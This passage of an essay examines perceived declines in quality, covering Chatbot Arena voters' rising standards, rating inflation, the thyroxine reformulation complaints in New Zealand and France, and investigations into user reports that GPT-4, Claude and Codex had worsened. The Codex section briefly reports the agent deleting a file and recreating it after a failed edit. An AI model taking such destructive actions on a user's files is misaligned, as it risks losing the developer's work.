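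If voters had kept the same standard, an improvement of that size should have made "both are bad" votes much rarer. Instead, their share of all votes rose from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

Voters rejected the same pair about 17.8 percentage points more often in August 2024 than in May 2023, but the overall rejection rate rose by only 1.2 points, so better models must have lowered it by about 16.6 points. By this rough subtraction, voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected something like 3% of the pairs in August 2024. These figures only indicate the scale of the effect, because the 17.8 is uncertain and the change in standards cannot have shifted the rejection rate equally for strong and weak pairs.

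The choice of endpoints also makes the comparison slightly more striking. The monthly share ranged from 13.8% to 20.6%, and August 2024 was the highest month. The log covers only the first two weeks of that month, and traffic surged and rejections jumped in the second. Comparing May 2023 with one of the lower months would have shown some improvement, though far less than the models improved.

A flat rating is weak evidence that the thing being rated has not changed, unless there is a separate reason to believe that the standard stayed the same. On Chatbot Arena, rejections did not fall even though the models improved. This weakens the argument that morals have not declined because people's ratings of one another have stayed flat.

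The Arena votes do not show that morals fell. They also do little to weaken the evidence from steady answers about specific acts, because a question about whether someone gave blood leaves less room for interpretation than Arena voters had in deciding what "bad" meant. They do more to weaken the evidence from steady answers about whether people are helpful or respectful.

The same doubt applies to other ratings that stay flat over time. Chen and colleagues mention the finding that rising national income has not brought lasting increases in reported happiness. People may be no happier, but they may also judge their lives by a higher standard, in which case a steady average is a poor measure of how much their lives have improved.

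### Why a standard would follow progress

One possible explanation is Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which past experience sets the reference point for each new judgment. Suppose for simplicity that the reference point is a plain average, and that someone has used ten AI systems each worth 50 out of 100, so their reference point is 50. One encounter with a system worth 90 raises it only to 53.6, but six such encounters raise it to 65. An old system worth 55 is then below the reference point instead of above it, even though the system hasn't changed.

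This also explains why a single impressive answer might make no visible difference. Chen and colleagues found that voters did not become harsher right after seeing a strong model. The test was fair because the site chose which models voters saw. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, verdicts were very slightly milder after a strong model.

A second tradition, expectation-confirmation theory, comes from research on customer satisfaction and why people keep using software. It holds that satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what the customer expected, and that falling short of expectations affects satisfaction more than exceeding them. Researchers in this tradition usually measure what people expect of a particular product. Voters on Chatbot Arena do not know which model wrote an answer, so they cannot judge it against that model's reputation.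 Any expectations they have must therefore be about AI in general, which is why the researchers think that one company's progress can make another company's unchanged product seem worse.

Voters may also have widened their idea of a bad answer as poor answers became less common on the site, much as the students in the experiments on rare targets came to count more dots as blue.

All of these accounts fit the votes, but none has passed a direct test. The log does not show which AI systems a voter had used elsewhere. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so any effect of better models cannot be separated from the effect of anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as familiarity with chatbots or the novelty wearing off. The evidence from the arrival of new leading models is also inconsistent. Rejections of unchanged pairs rose by 5.0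 points when gpt-4o-2024-05-13 appeared but fell by 1.3 points when gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 did.

### Where ratings drift upwards

Raters can also become more lenient. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' ratings of sellers had become much more positive over time in five online marketplaces. In the one they could study closely, much of the rise came without greater satisfaction, which they call reputation inflation.

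That marketplace connects employers with freelancers for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. In the 2020 working version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues report that the average score rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, while the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. To check whether freelancers had simply improved, the researchers looked for signs of satisfaction less affected by the pressure to be kind.

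One was private feedback, which the site also collected from employers for ten months and promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. For the same jobs, private scores fell while public scores rose slowly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public.

The other was the written comments. The researchers trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones. By this estimate, more than half of the increase over six years was inflation. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If written praise had inflated too, inflation would account for an even larger share of the increase.

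Filippas and colleagues favour the explanation that employers dislike harming freelancers with bad ratings. As average scores rise, four stars begins to look like a warning, so employers who want to be kind give five. A natural test came when the site began publishing the private scores in averaged batches. Employers were still hard to identify and had little reason to fear revenge, yet the scores started to rise at once. John Horton, one of the researchers, said in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022) that such systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance".

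On Chatbot Arena nobody's livelihood depends on a vote and voters don't know whom they would hurt, which may be why their standards were free to rise. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, studied about 5.45 million English-language reviews on the wine site Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the ratings that a model predicted from the text stayed almost level. The rise was much smaller than among freelancers, but because drinkers were rating bottles rather than people, some pressure other than kindness to an individual must have contributed to it. Expert reviewers, whom the researchers had expected to resist this pressure, inflated their scores slightly more than the others did.

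Platforms can try to pin down what each score means. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test, on a large online labour market, of scales that use words and are weighted towards the positive end. Employers can choose from several degrees of praise, which makes it easier to separate good work from excellent work. These scales would not reveal whether the words slowly changed their meaning.

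### What the votes leave open

The votes cannot show whether people raised their standards or began to read more closely, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If people only raised their standards, the verdicts of 2023 and 2024 are equally accurate by the standards of their time. If people learned to spot invented facts and broken code, the harsher verdicts of 2024 are more accurate, and many answers that satisfied people in 2023 should not have.

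The researchers suggest having voters judge answers with known flaws. If later voters catch more of the flaws, closer reading is at least part of the explanation. If they catch the same number but reject more answers, their standards have risen. To test the adaptation theory directly, the researchers also propose showing some people stronger AI systems and others weaker ones, then asking everyone to rate the same saved answers.

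People who vote on Chatbot Arena choose to spend time comparing AI models, so they probably follow new releases more closely than most users do. Their standards may have risen faster than those of people who open one chatbot a few times a week.

The record also stops in August 2024, and later data are not directly comparable. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Ties and "both are bad" together made up 27.5% of them, compared with 35.7% in the period that Chen and colleagues studied. This drop is not enough to show that the models had begun to improve faster than people's standards rose, because the published total does not separate rejections from ties, the models and prompts were different, and the site, then called LMArena, introduced a new interface on 27 May, during the collection (LMArena, 2025).

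Newer data should make it possible to extend this analysis. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) counted 7.15 million blind text votes on 369 models by July 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on a broad index of AI capability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and each leader has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. If people's standards rise as models improve, verdicts on any model that stayed on the site unchanged through those years should have become even harsher. If the verdicts levelled off while new models kept improving, something else probably caused verdicts to grow harsher in 2023 and 2024.

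## Complaints after a medicine was reformulated: two thyroxine cases

Manufacturers sometimes change a medicine and expect patients not to notice. A perceived decline is harder to judge in these cases than in Chatbot Arena, where visitors increasingly rejected models that had not changed at all. One such medicine is levothyroxine, a synthetic copy of the thyroid hormone thyroxine, which people with an underactive thyroid gland take, usually for life. It was reformulated in New Zealand and later in France. In both countries the active ingredient stayed the same, complaints rose far above their usual level, and officials said the new tablets were equivalent to the old ones.

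Patients need different doses of thyroxine, and doctors find the right one by measuring thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The pituitary gland releases more TSH when the body has too little thyroid hormone and less when it has too much. A patient who is stable on one tablet may need a new dose after switching to another that delivers slightly more or less thyroxine.

### New Zealand's new tablet

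Since 1973 New Zealand's government had funded only one brand of thyroxine, Eltroxin, and about 70,000 people took it. In 2007 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the inert ingredients, though the thyroxine still came from Austria. According to *Eltroxin Formulation Change*, by the country's medicines regulator, Medsafe, cellulose, talc and silica replaced lactose and acacia. The 100-microgram tablet changed from yellow to white.

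In the more than thirty years before October 2007, the national monitoring centre received 14 reports of side effects from thyroxine. bpac (2008), a service that advises New Zealand's doctors, counted 462 reports about the new tablet by 4 August 2008. Of these, 419 arrived after news stories in mid-June, and the rate rose from little more than one a week before the stories to about sixty a week after them. The total passed 1,400 within 18 months, or about one report for every fifty patients.

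The tablets were the same throughout the country, but news coverage varied by region. Local newspapers in Bay of Plenty, Canterbury and Southland covered the story heavily. Those regions have 22% of the population and sent 41% of the reports, while Auckland, where the media paid less attention, has 31% of the population and sent 16%. Per head, the three regions sent between three and four times as many reports as Auckland. This is strong evidence that coverage increased reporting, although newspapers may also have covered the story most where more patients were already complaining.

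Patients had other reasons for suspicion. Many did not know their tablets were going to change, and no other brand was available. Rumours spread online that the new tablets came from India and contained genetically modified ingredients. People also suspected the government's drug-buying agency of trying to save money, but the new tablets cost more.

Independent tests found the right ingredients and the right amount of thyroxine in the tablets. The evidence on absorption was less reassuring. In the manufacturer's trial, 36 healthy volunteers took a dose of the new tablet and a dose of an earlier version, once sold in New Zealand and still sold in Europe. Regulators call two medicines bioequivalent if they deliver much the same amount of drug to the blood. Usually, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the average amounts must lie within 80% to 125%.

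After a correction for the hormone that volunteers make naturally, the interval was 82% to 98% for total exposure and 77% to 89% for the peak level. Medsafe accepted the peak result, although it fell outside the limits, because levothyroxine stays in the body for days and its peak matters little. But the whole interval for total exposure lies below 100%, so volunteers probably absorbed slightly less from the new tablet. That result would have failed the tighter limits of 90% to 111% that European regulators now apply to levothyroxine.

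A small shortfall would not harm most patients. Medsafe (2008) told doctors that a 15% to 20% rise or fall in the effective dose was unlikely to push a patient's TSH outside the normal range if it started in the middle. For patients near the edge of the range, a smaller rise or fall could do so. Medsafe says publicly that it expects a small number of levothyroxine patients to notice a stronger or weaker effect after any such change.

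Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September 2008. The government approved two other brands in October, and reports fell to 177 that month and 21 in November. By June 2009 many patients had gone back to Eltroxin, and about 80% of thyroxine users were taking the reformulated tablet. They probably would not have gone back if it had made most of them ill. But the other 20% were about 14,000 people, ten times the number of reports, so the 80% figure does not show that the tablet suited everyone.

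### How expecting symptoms can cause them

A nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect, is a symptom or fault that people experience because they expect it. *The Nocebo Effect*, a medical review that uses Eltroxin as one example, describes these effects in trials of treatments for migraine, depression and multiple sclerosis, and links them to the side effects that researchers list on consent forms.

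In 2007, Mondaini and colleagues tested the effect of a warning. They gave finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate, to two randomly chosen groups of men and told only one group that it might cause sexual problems. Over the following year, 24 of the 55 men who were warned reported such problems, compared with 8 of the 52 who were not. Both groups took the same drug, so the warning must account for most of the gap. It may have caused problems or made men more willing to mention them.

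The SAMSON trial, which Wood and colleagues published in 2020, also measured how people felt when they took nothing. It recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, each was due to spend four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four without tablets, in random order. They scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100, without knowing which tablet they were taking. The average was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The placebo therefore produced nearly nine tenths of the increase seen with the statin (7.4 of 8.3 points). These participants were not typical statin users, since all of them had already had a bad experience with the drugs.

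Patients can also blame a new tablet for symptoms they would have had anyway. Suppose that 10% of the 70,000 Eltroxin patients get a headache, a rash or an upset stomach in an ordinary month. Almost none of these 7,000 people would report it to the regulator, because few people suspect a tablet they have taken for years. If one in ten of them now hears about the new formula and blames it, and half of those send in a report, the regulator receives 350 reports in a month even though nobody feels any worse than before. Like the drivers who found old pits in their windshields, these patients have noticed something real but are wrong about when or why it began.

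About half of the symptoms reported in New Zealand, such as weight gain, lethargy and depression, can come from too little thyroid hormone. Others, such as eye pain and itching, are hard to explain by a small change in dose, so expectation or coincidence is more likely. But weight gain and lethargy fit every explanation, because they are also common among people whose treatment has not changed.

Expectation does not explain all the reports. There were 43 in the eight months before the media stories of mid-June 2008, three times as many as in the previous three decades. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) reject the idea that this was just a health scare. They argue that side effects are normally heavily under-reported, and that the media attention led patients to report ones they would otherwise not have mentioned.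 This is plausible, since 14 reports in thirty years cannot be a complete record for a drug with tens of thousands of users. But publicity also prompts more reports of symptoms that the drug did not cause, and the total does not show how many reports are of each kind.

Events in Israel are harder to attribute to publicity. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that after Eltroxin's composition changed there in February 2011, health professionals began to hear of adverse events, mostly signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone. They did not connect these with the tablet because they did not know it had changed. Patients may have noticed that the tablet looked different, but a public scare can hardly have prompted those first complaints. Denmark also had hundreds of reports after a similar change in 2006, which is hard to reconcile with Medsafe's claim, in Scoop's *Media statement* of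 September 2008, that comparable countries were not receiving more reports.

### France changes two million prescriptions

In March 2017 Merck launched a new formula of Levothyrox, the tablet that most French thyroxine patients took. The French authorities had asked for tablets that would keep their strength better in storage. Mannitol and citric acid replaced lactose, and by June about 2.2 million patients had moved to the new formula. By mid-April 2018, 31,411 patients had reported side effects, or 1.43% of those who changed, according to the official count given in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* (Concordet, Gandia and colleagues, 2019). *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that patients submitted about 32,000 reports of adverse effects in 2017, 42% of all those collected in a year.

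Investigators often assume that there are many times more reactions than are reported. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the French medicines agency, ANSM, thought the gap was much smaller for Levothyrox, partly because so many patients were sending in reports themselves. ANSM (2018) concluded that patients had the same kinds of side effects as with the old formula, but reported them with a "totally unexpected" frequency. It could not identify a group at particular risk or suggest a cause.

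Blood tests were available for 1,745 of the patients who complained. After the change, 67% had normal TSH, 23% had too little thyroid hormone and 10% had too much. If a wrong dose had caused most of the symptoms, patients with too little hormone should have reported different symptoms from patients with too much, but ANSM found a similar pattern in every group. The new formula may still have disturbed hormone levels in some of the 33% with abnormal results. To estimate how many, investigators would need to know what percentage of patients who changed tablets and did not complain also had abnormal results.

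Researchers at ANSM then used national health insurance records to look for harm without relying on anyone's reports. Dray-Spira, Colas and colleagues (2018), in *Lévothyrox : Etude de pharmaco-épidémiologie*, compared patients aged 10 to 85 who had collected the new formula between April and June 2017 with patients who had taken the old one a year earlier. The comparison covered more than two million people with matching social and medical characteristics. The final results, in ANSM's *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019), showed no sign of an increase in serious health problems, such as deaths and hospital stays, in the months after the change. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien (2019) adds that patients did not use more painkillers, migraine drugs or other medicines for the symptoms they had reported. Their TSH was measured 31% more often, which could mean that their hormone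 levels were unstable or that they and their doctors were worried.

This is good evidence against widespread harm, but weaker evidence against mild harm in a few people. Suppose 20% of patients take painkillers in an ordinary month. If everyone who reported side effects had started taking them, the share would have risen to about 21%, which a study of two million people should easily detect. If only one in ten of those who reported side effects had, the share would have risen to 20.1%, and a difference that small could arise between any two years.

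ANSM also found that the average dose hardly changed after patients switched to the new formula. That could be because nobody needed a different dose, or because some patients needed more and about as many needed less.

### Equal on average, different for individuals

Suppose 1,000 patients each rate their health at 70 out of 100 before switching tablets. Afterwards most feel the same, some absorb less of the drug and feel worse, and others, who had been getting slightly too little, feel better.

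| Patients | Rating with the old tablet | Rating with the new tablet |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 70 | 70 |

A trial that compares only averages finds no difference. A regulator that collects complaints hears from the 50 patients who feel worse but not from those who feel better, so its records suggest that the tablet harms 5% of patients and helps nobody. Both findings are accurate but incomplete. The same can happen when a fault in an AI product affects only some of its users.

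Concordet and colleagues argued that the French trial could have missed such a pattern. Merck had given 204 healthy volunteers one dose of each formula and compared average exposure, meaning the total amount of hormone in the blood over 72 hours. The averages were less than 1% apart, and the confidence interval lay within the European limits of 90% to 111%. Concordet and colleagues accept that the trial followed the rules, but they object that equal averages do not show whether a patient already settled on the old formula can safely change to the new one.

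A reanalysis of the raw data published by ANSM divided each volunteer's exposure with the new formula by the same person's exposure with the old one.

| Exposure with the new formula, divided by exposure with the old | Volunteers, with their own hormone subtracted | Volunteers, with all hormone counted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.90 to 1.11 | 67 | 170 |
| 1.11 to 1.25 | 26 | 15 |
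| Above 1.25 | 39 | 0 |

With the volunteers' own hormone subtracted, as European rules require, 137 of the 204 fell outside the range of 0.90 to 1.11. There were 72 below it and 65 above, so the differences almost cancelled out in the average. Counting all the hormone makes the two formulas look much more alike, but Concordet and colleagues warned that this may not apply to patients. A healthy thyroid can make less hormone when a dose arrives, which evens out the total, while a patient's thyroid may be unable to adjust. They suggested mannitol, which can speed the passage of food and drugs through the gut, as a possible cause of the individual differences.

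In reply, five Merck employees (Munafo, Krebs-Brown and colleagues, 2019) pointed out in *Comment on "Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations"* that the volunteers' own bodies had produced about two thirds of the hormone in their blood, and that subtracting this share magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose the true total is 300 units on both occasions, of which 200 are the volunteer's own. If the laboratory measures 290 for the old formula and 310 for the new one, the ratio of the totals is 1.07, which is within the limits. After the subtraction, the figures are 90 and 110, a ratio of 1.22.

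Munafo and colleagues simulated 10,000 people taking identical tablets twice, with a laboratory error of about 10% as the only source of variation. In the simulation, 66.0% of the ratios fell outside the range, almost the same as the 67% in the real trial. When they counted all the hormone, however, 4.75% of the simulated people fell outside the range, compared with 17% of the real volunteers, so laboratory error cannot explain the whole spread. They also noted that mannitol affects the gut at doses 11 to 34 times higher than the amount in a 100-microgram tablet.

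The rest could be ordinary variation, since the same person does not absorb the same tablet equally well every time. In another letter, Lechat, Ropers and colleagues (2019) simulated 10,000 trials of 204 people in which nobody consistently absorbed one formula better than the other. In almost every simulated trial, at least as many people fell outside the range as in the real one. Ordinary variation is therefore enough to produce the result, but the simulation does not rule out individual differences, because its estimate of ordinary variation came from the French trial itself. Each volunteer in that trial took each formula only once, so the estimate would also include any consistent difference in how that person absorbed the two formulas.

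Nicolas (2019) also objected to applying the range of 0.90 to 1.11 to individuals, arguing that regulators had validated it only for averages. That is a fair criticism of the headline finding that most volunteers fell outside the range, but it does not answer the point that a trial of averages leaves open whether the two formulations are equivalent for individual patients.

In *Authors' Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al.* (2019), Concordet, Gandia and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the formulas differed for individual patients. They called their figure a "warning signal" and said that the company, which had the full data, should investigate it. They proposed a trial in which each volunteer takes each formula twice. Someone who absorbs 20% less from the new formula both times probably responds differently to it, while someone who absorbs less the first time and more the second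 shows only ordinary variation. In *Authors' Reply to Coste et al.* (2019), they added that they had not tried to explain the symptoms in their article.

French politicians still treated the analysis as an explanation for the complaints. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy cited the study as finding significant differences between the formulas "in 50% of cases" and mentioned patients' cramps, dizziness and memory loss. Answering another question there, the health ministry said the new formula's quality was "scientifically established". The ministry could be right about the quality even if some patients had done badly on the new tablets.

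Lechat and colleagues reject the argument about individual absorption but still think that the change of formula caused most of the excess complaints. The old tablets could contain up to 110% of the stated dose when they left the factory, to allow for hormone breaking down in storage. The new ones had to contain 98% to 105% when they left the factory and at least 95% at the end of a shorter shelf life. Some patients' daily dose could therefore have changed by up to 10%, depending on the age of their previous batch, and this was enough to cause symptoms in very sensitive patients. On this account, some patients felt worse because the drug had become more consistent. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for ANSM's finding that symptoms were similar in patients with too little, too much and normal amounts of hormone.

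Some patients still take the old formula of Levothyrox, although the wave of complaints has passed. ANSM's *Médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2020) reports a 90% fall in serious cases for Levothyrox in an analysis covering April 2018 to August 2019. The old formula returned to French pharmacies under the name Euthyrox. *Lévothyrox : l'ancienne formulation disponible jusqu'en 2028* (Coucke-Haddad, 2025) reports that it will stay on sale until the end of 2028 and that the agency is urging patients to see their doctors about a replacement.

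### Three different claims

The claims that the average has not changed, that nobody has changed and that the symptoms are not real are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The French trial and insurance records support the claim that average exposure and rates of serious illness did not change. The evidence from New Zealand is weaker, because the trial was small and volunteers probably absorbed slightly less from the new tablet.

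The claim that nobody was affected has little support in either country. Medsafe expected a few patients to notice a difference, and Lechat and colleagues think that some French patients needed a new dose. The number affected is unknown and cannot be worked out from the complaints, which include nocebo effects and coincidences and leave out anyone who felt better or did not report an effect.

The symptoms could have been real even if every tablet was perfectly equivalent. Participants in the SAMSON trial had symptoms on a placebo that they did not have without tablets. Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes ANSM's conclusion that the new formula showed no toxicity of its own and that the results reflected "difficulties" some patients had with the change. Patients had complained in particular that nobody had told them enough about the change.

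The right treatment depends on the cause of the symptoms. If a patient's TSH has changed, they need a new dose, and reassurance could delay it. If the symptoms come from expectation, a higher dose will not help and may cause harm. Telling the patient that nothing is wrong is also unlikely to help, but showing them their own results may. After the SAMSON trial, the researchers showed participants how their symptoms had varied between statin, placebo and no tablets, and six months later half of them were taking statins again.

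## When users said an AI product had got worse

The Arena study left out AI products whose makers could change them without notice, and users who complain that one of these has got worse may be right. Since 2023, researchers, companies and one outside developer have investigated several waves of these complaints. They usually found that something had changed, though rarely what users suspected, and the companies had at first seen nothing unusual in their own data.

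### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports one widely viewed claim, that OpenAI had lowered the model's quality to save computing time and money. OpenAI denied it, and the people complaining thought the company was trying to make them doubt their own experience. Sceptics mostly thought that people who used ChatGPT more had begun to notice its limits, much as drivers in Seattle had begun to notice the pits in their windshields.

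Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) could test this directly in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* because OpenAI had kept the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 available through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. They gave both snapshots the same tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and its accuracy on 500 questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

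Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero, although neither could tell a prime from any other number. They therefore tested the model on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that it could not take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. The March version called nearly all of these prime too, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The March version often wrote out the right divisors to try, then concluded that none of them worked, without showing any division.

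Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised their paper that October and tested a mixture of primes and composites. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If primes and composites were equally common, always answering "no" would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March result fits it less well, because giving the same answer every time could not score 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the easiest composites, which may be why they saw no skill in either version.

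In the second disputed test, the researchers gave GPT-4 fifty easy programming problems, told it to return only the code, and submitted its answers to an online judge. The June version put formatting marks around its code, of the kind that chat windows use to display code, and the judge could not run it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. When the researchers removed the extra text for the revised paper, the June version did better than the March one.

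| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged 500 prime numbers correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Judged a mixture of primes and composites correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed the tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed the tests once the extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Put its answer in brackets exactly as instructed | 99.5% | 0.5% |
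| Answered questions from opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The large drop on the test with brackets may reflect only a small change in formatting. The June version put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter, and the scoring counted that as a failure. Formatting could also make a model falsely appear to improve. On questions that required searching Wikipedia through another company's software, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one of the March examples, the model had found the right answer but written it in a form the software could not read.

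Narayanan and Kapoor explain such results by distinguishing a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs so much that companies never repeat it for the same model. Companies then shape its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and done regularly. Behaviour can therefore change a great deal while capabilities stay largely the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in the first version of the paper that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities.

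There may still have been a small loss. The researchers' revised paper reported a fall of about four points on the medical questions, which has no obvious formatting explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that fine-tuning can suppress a capability, which is then lost in practice to users who don't know the new prompt that would bring it back. They write that it is "little comfort" to these users to hear that the ability still exists. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Misra, a user who had built data interfaces with GPT, as saying that an application "starts misbehaving" when the underlying model changes without notice.

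Whether GPT-4 had declined therefore depended on how it was used. Developers whose programs directly ran the code it wrote were right to complain that the June version was worse. People who read the same code in a chat window probably found it easier to copy. The comparison did not support the claim that OpenAI had secretly made the model cheaper to run and less able, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not suggesting it. Because the comparison used two fixed snapshots, it also could not show what ChatGPT's users had experienced from week to week.

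### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to report worse answers. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, the systems that run the models had three separate faults.

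The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing some servers for inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a routing error sent some short requests to them. Those requests got worse answers. At first the error affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work among servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

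The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use one type of chip. The model then occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code.

The third bug was harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random from the most likely. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but under certain conditions the method returned completely wrong results. A December 2024 patch for a related problem had accidentally hidden this error. Engineers removed the patch in late August 2025 because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The error came and went with unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work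 once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trials on small groups of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of a task may leave the final score unchanged. The first fault was rare. Even if every misrouted request in early August had produced a useless answer, the average quality across all Sonnet 4 requests would have fallen by less than 1%. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which were often the ones they needed.

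The reports contradicted one another for a simpler reason. Routing was "sticky", so once a server had handled a person's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose 100 people each send ten requests in an hour when 16% of requests go to the wrong servers. If the software chose a server afresh each time, about 83 people would get at least one bad answer, and most would remember an occasional lapse. If each person stayed with one server, 16 people would get ten bad answers and the other 84 would get none. The 16 would say that Claude was broken and the 84 would say that it was fine, each describing their own experience accurately.

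About 30% of Claude Code users who were active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some had many. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted messages never exceeded 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The second and third faults did not reach either service, and they affected different models on different dates. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like random, inconsistent degradation", and a wave of imaginary complaints would look the same.

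Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately find the cause, because the change they had made that day seemed too ordinary to suspect. They deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after it began, and the fix reached the last platform two weeks later. Anthropic had known of the complaints for most of that time, but it missed the decline until it began to investigate.

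Many users had suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save computing power. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The three faults make that easier to believe because they explain the symptoms without such a motive, but nobody outside the company can verify the claim.

### Codex, and the fault that the investigation missed

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew around the release of a new Codex model on 15 September 2025. A coding agent reads and edits a developer's files and runs programs on the developer's computer. OpenAI's staff saw no sign of a problem in their own use or in the main product statistics, but the company assigned a group of engineers to investigate the complaints full time for a week. It published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

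Codex's engineers first improved the command for sending feedback, so that they could trace a problematic session through the whole system to the machine that had handled it. They were soon sorting more than a hundred issues a day. They also moved every employee onto the version that customers used, and removed more than sixty internal feature switches, any of which could have made one person's Codex differ from another's.

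They found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some of the older hardware performed slightly worse, so they took it out of service. A bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens explained reports that Codex had switched languages mid-sentence, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which was risky if anything interrupted it.

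When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, Codex asks the model to summarise the conversation and starts again from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's tests confirmed that results got worse as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used it. Developers were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. Because people were using Codex differently, the average result could fall even if OpenAI changed nothing. OpenAI was still partly responsible, because it had introduced compaction and admitted that its version could be better.

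OpenAI also tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no fall in performance. It checked the effects of web search and of two months of changes to the model's instructions, and found that neither had made Codex worse.

On 8 January 2026, an outside developer, johnzfitch, reported a fault that had been there throughout the investigation. The developer's timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* begins with version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025. That version contained a security routine that ran before the main program started and deleted certain settings that tell other programs where to find the software libraries they need. When Codex then launched a program, the program could not find its fast mathematical library or the library for the graphics chip, and it used a much slower substitute without showing an error message. Only people whose computers relied on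 those settings had the problem.

The developer proved the fault in two steps. First, the developer printed the settings inside and outside Codex and found that they were present in the developer's own terminal but empty in programs that Codex launched. The developer then timed the same work with and without the settings. One mathematical task took about 2.71 seconds without them, about eleven times as long as the 0.239 seconds it took with them. The developer also says that some work on graphics chips ran 100 to 300 times slower, a much looser estimate.

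OpenAI accepted the explanation and merged a fix the next day, a hundred days after the faulty release. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, it confirmed that the missing settings had caused "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked the developer by name for the investigation. According to the note attached to the fix, engineers had added the routine as a precaution rather than in response to any known security problem.

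This does not make the October conclusion false, because OpenAI had looked for a cause of consistent decline for everybody, and this fault affected only some users. It also cannot explain complaints from September, before the faulty version existed. But the October tests ran on versions from before and after the fault appeared and detected no difference, presumably because the test machines did not depend on the deleted settings. In October, OpenAI had also noticed sessions in which the model kept retrying slow tasks with longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. The developer lists timeouts among the effects of the missing settings, so the fault may explain some of those sessions, though nobody has checked.

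### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

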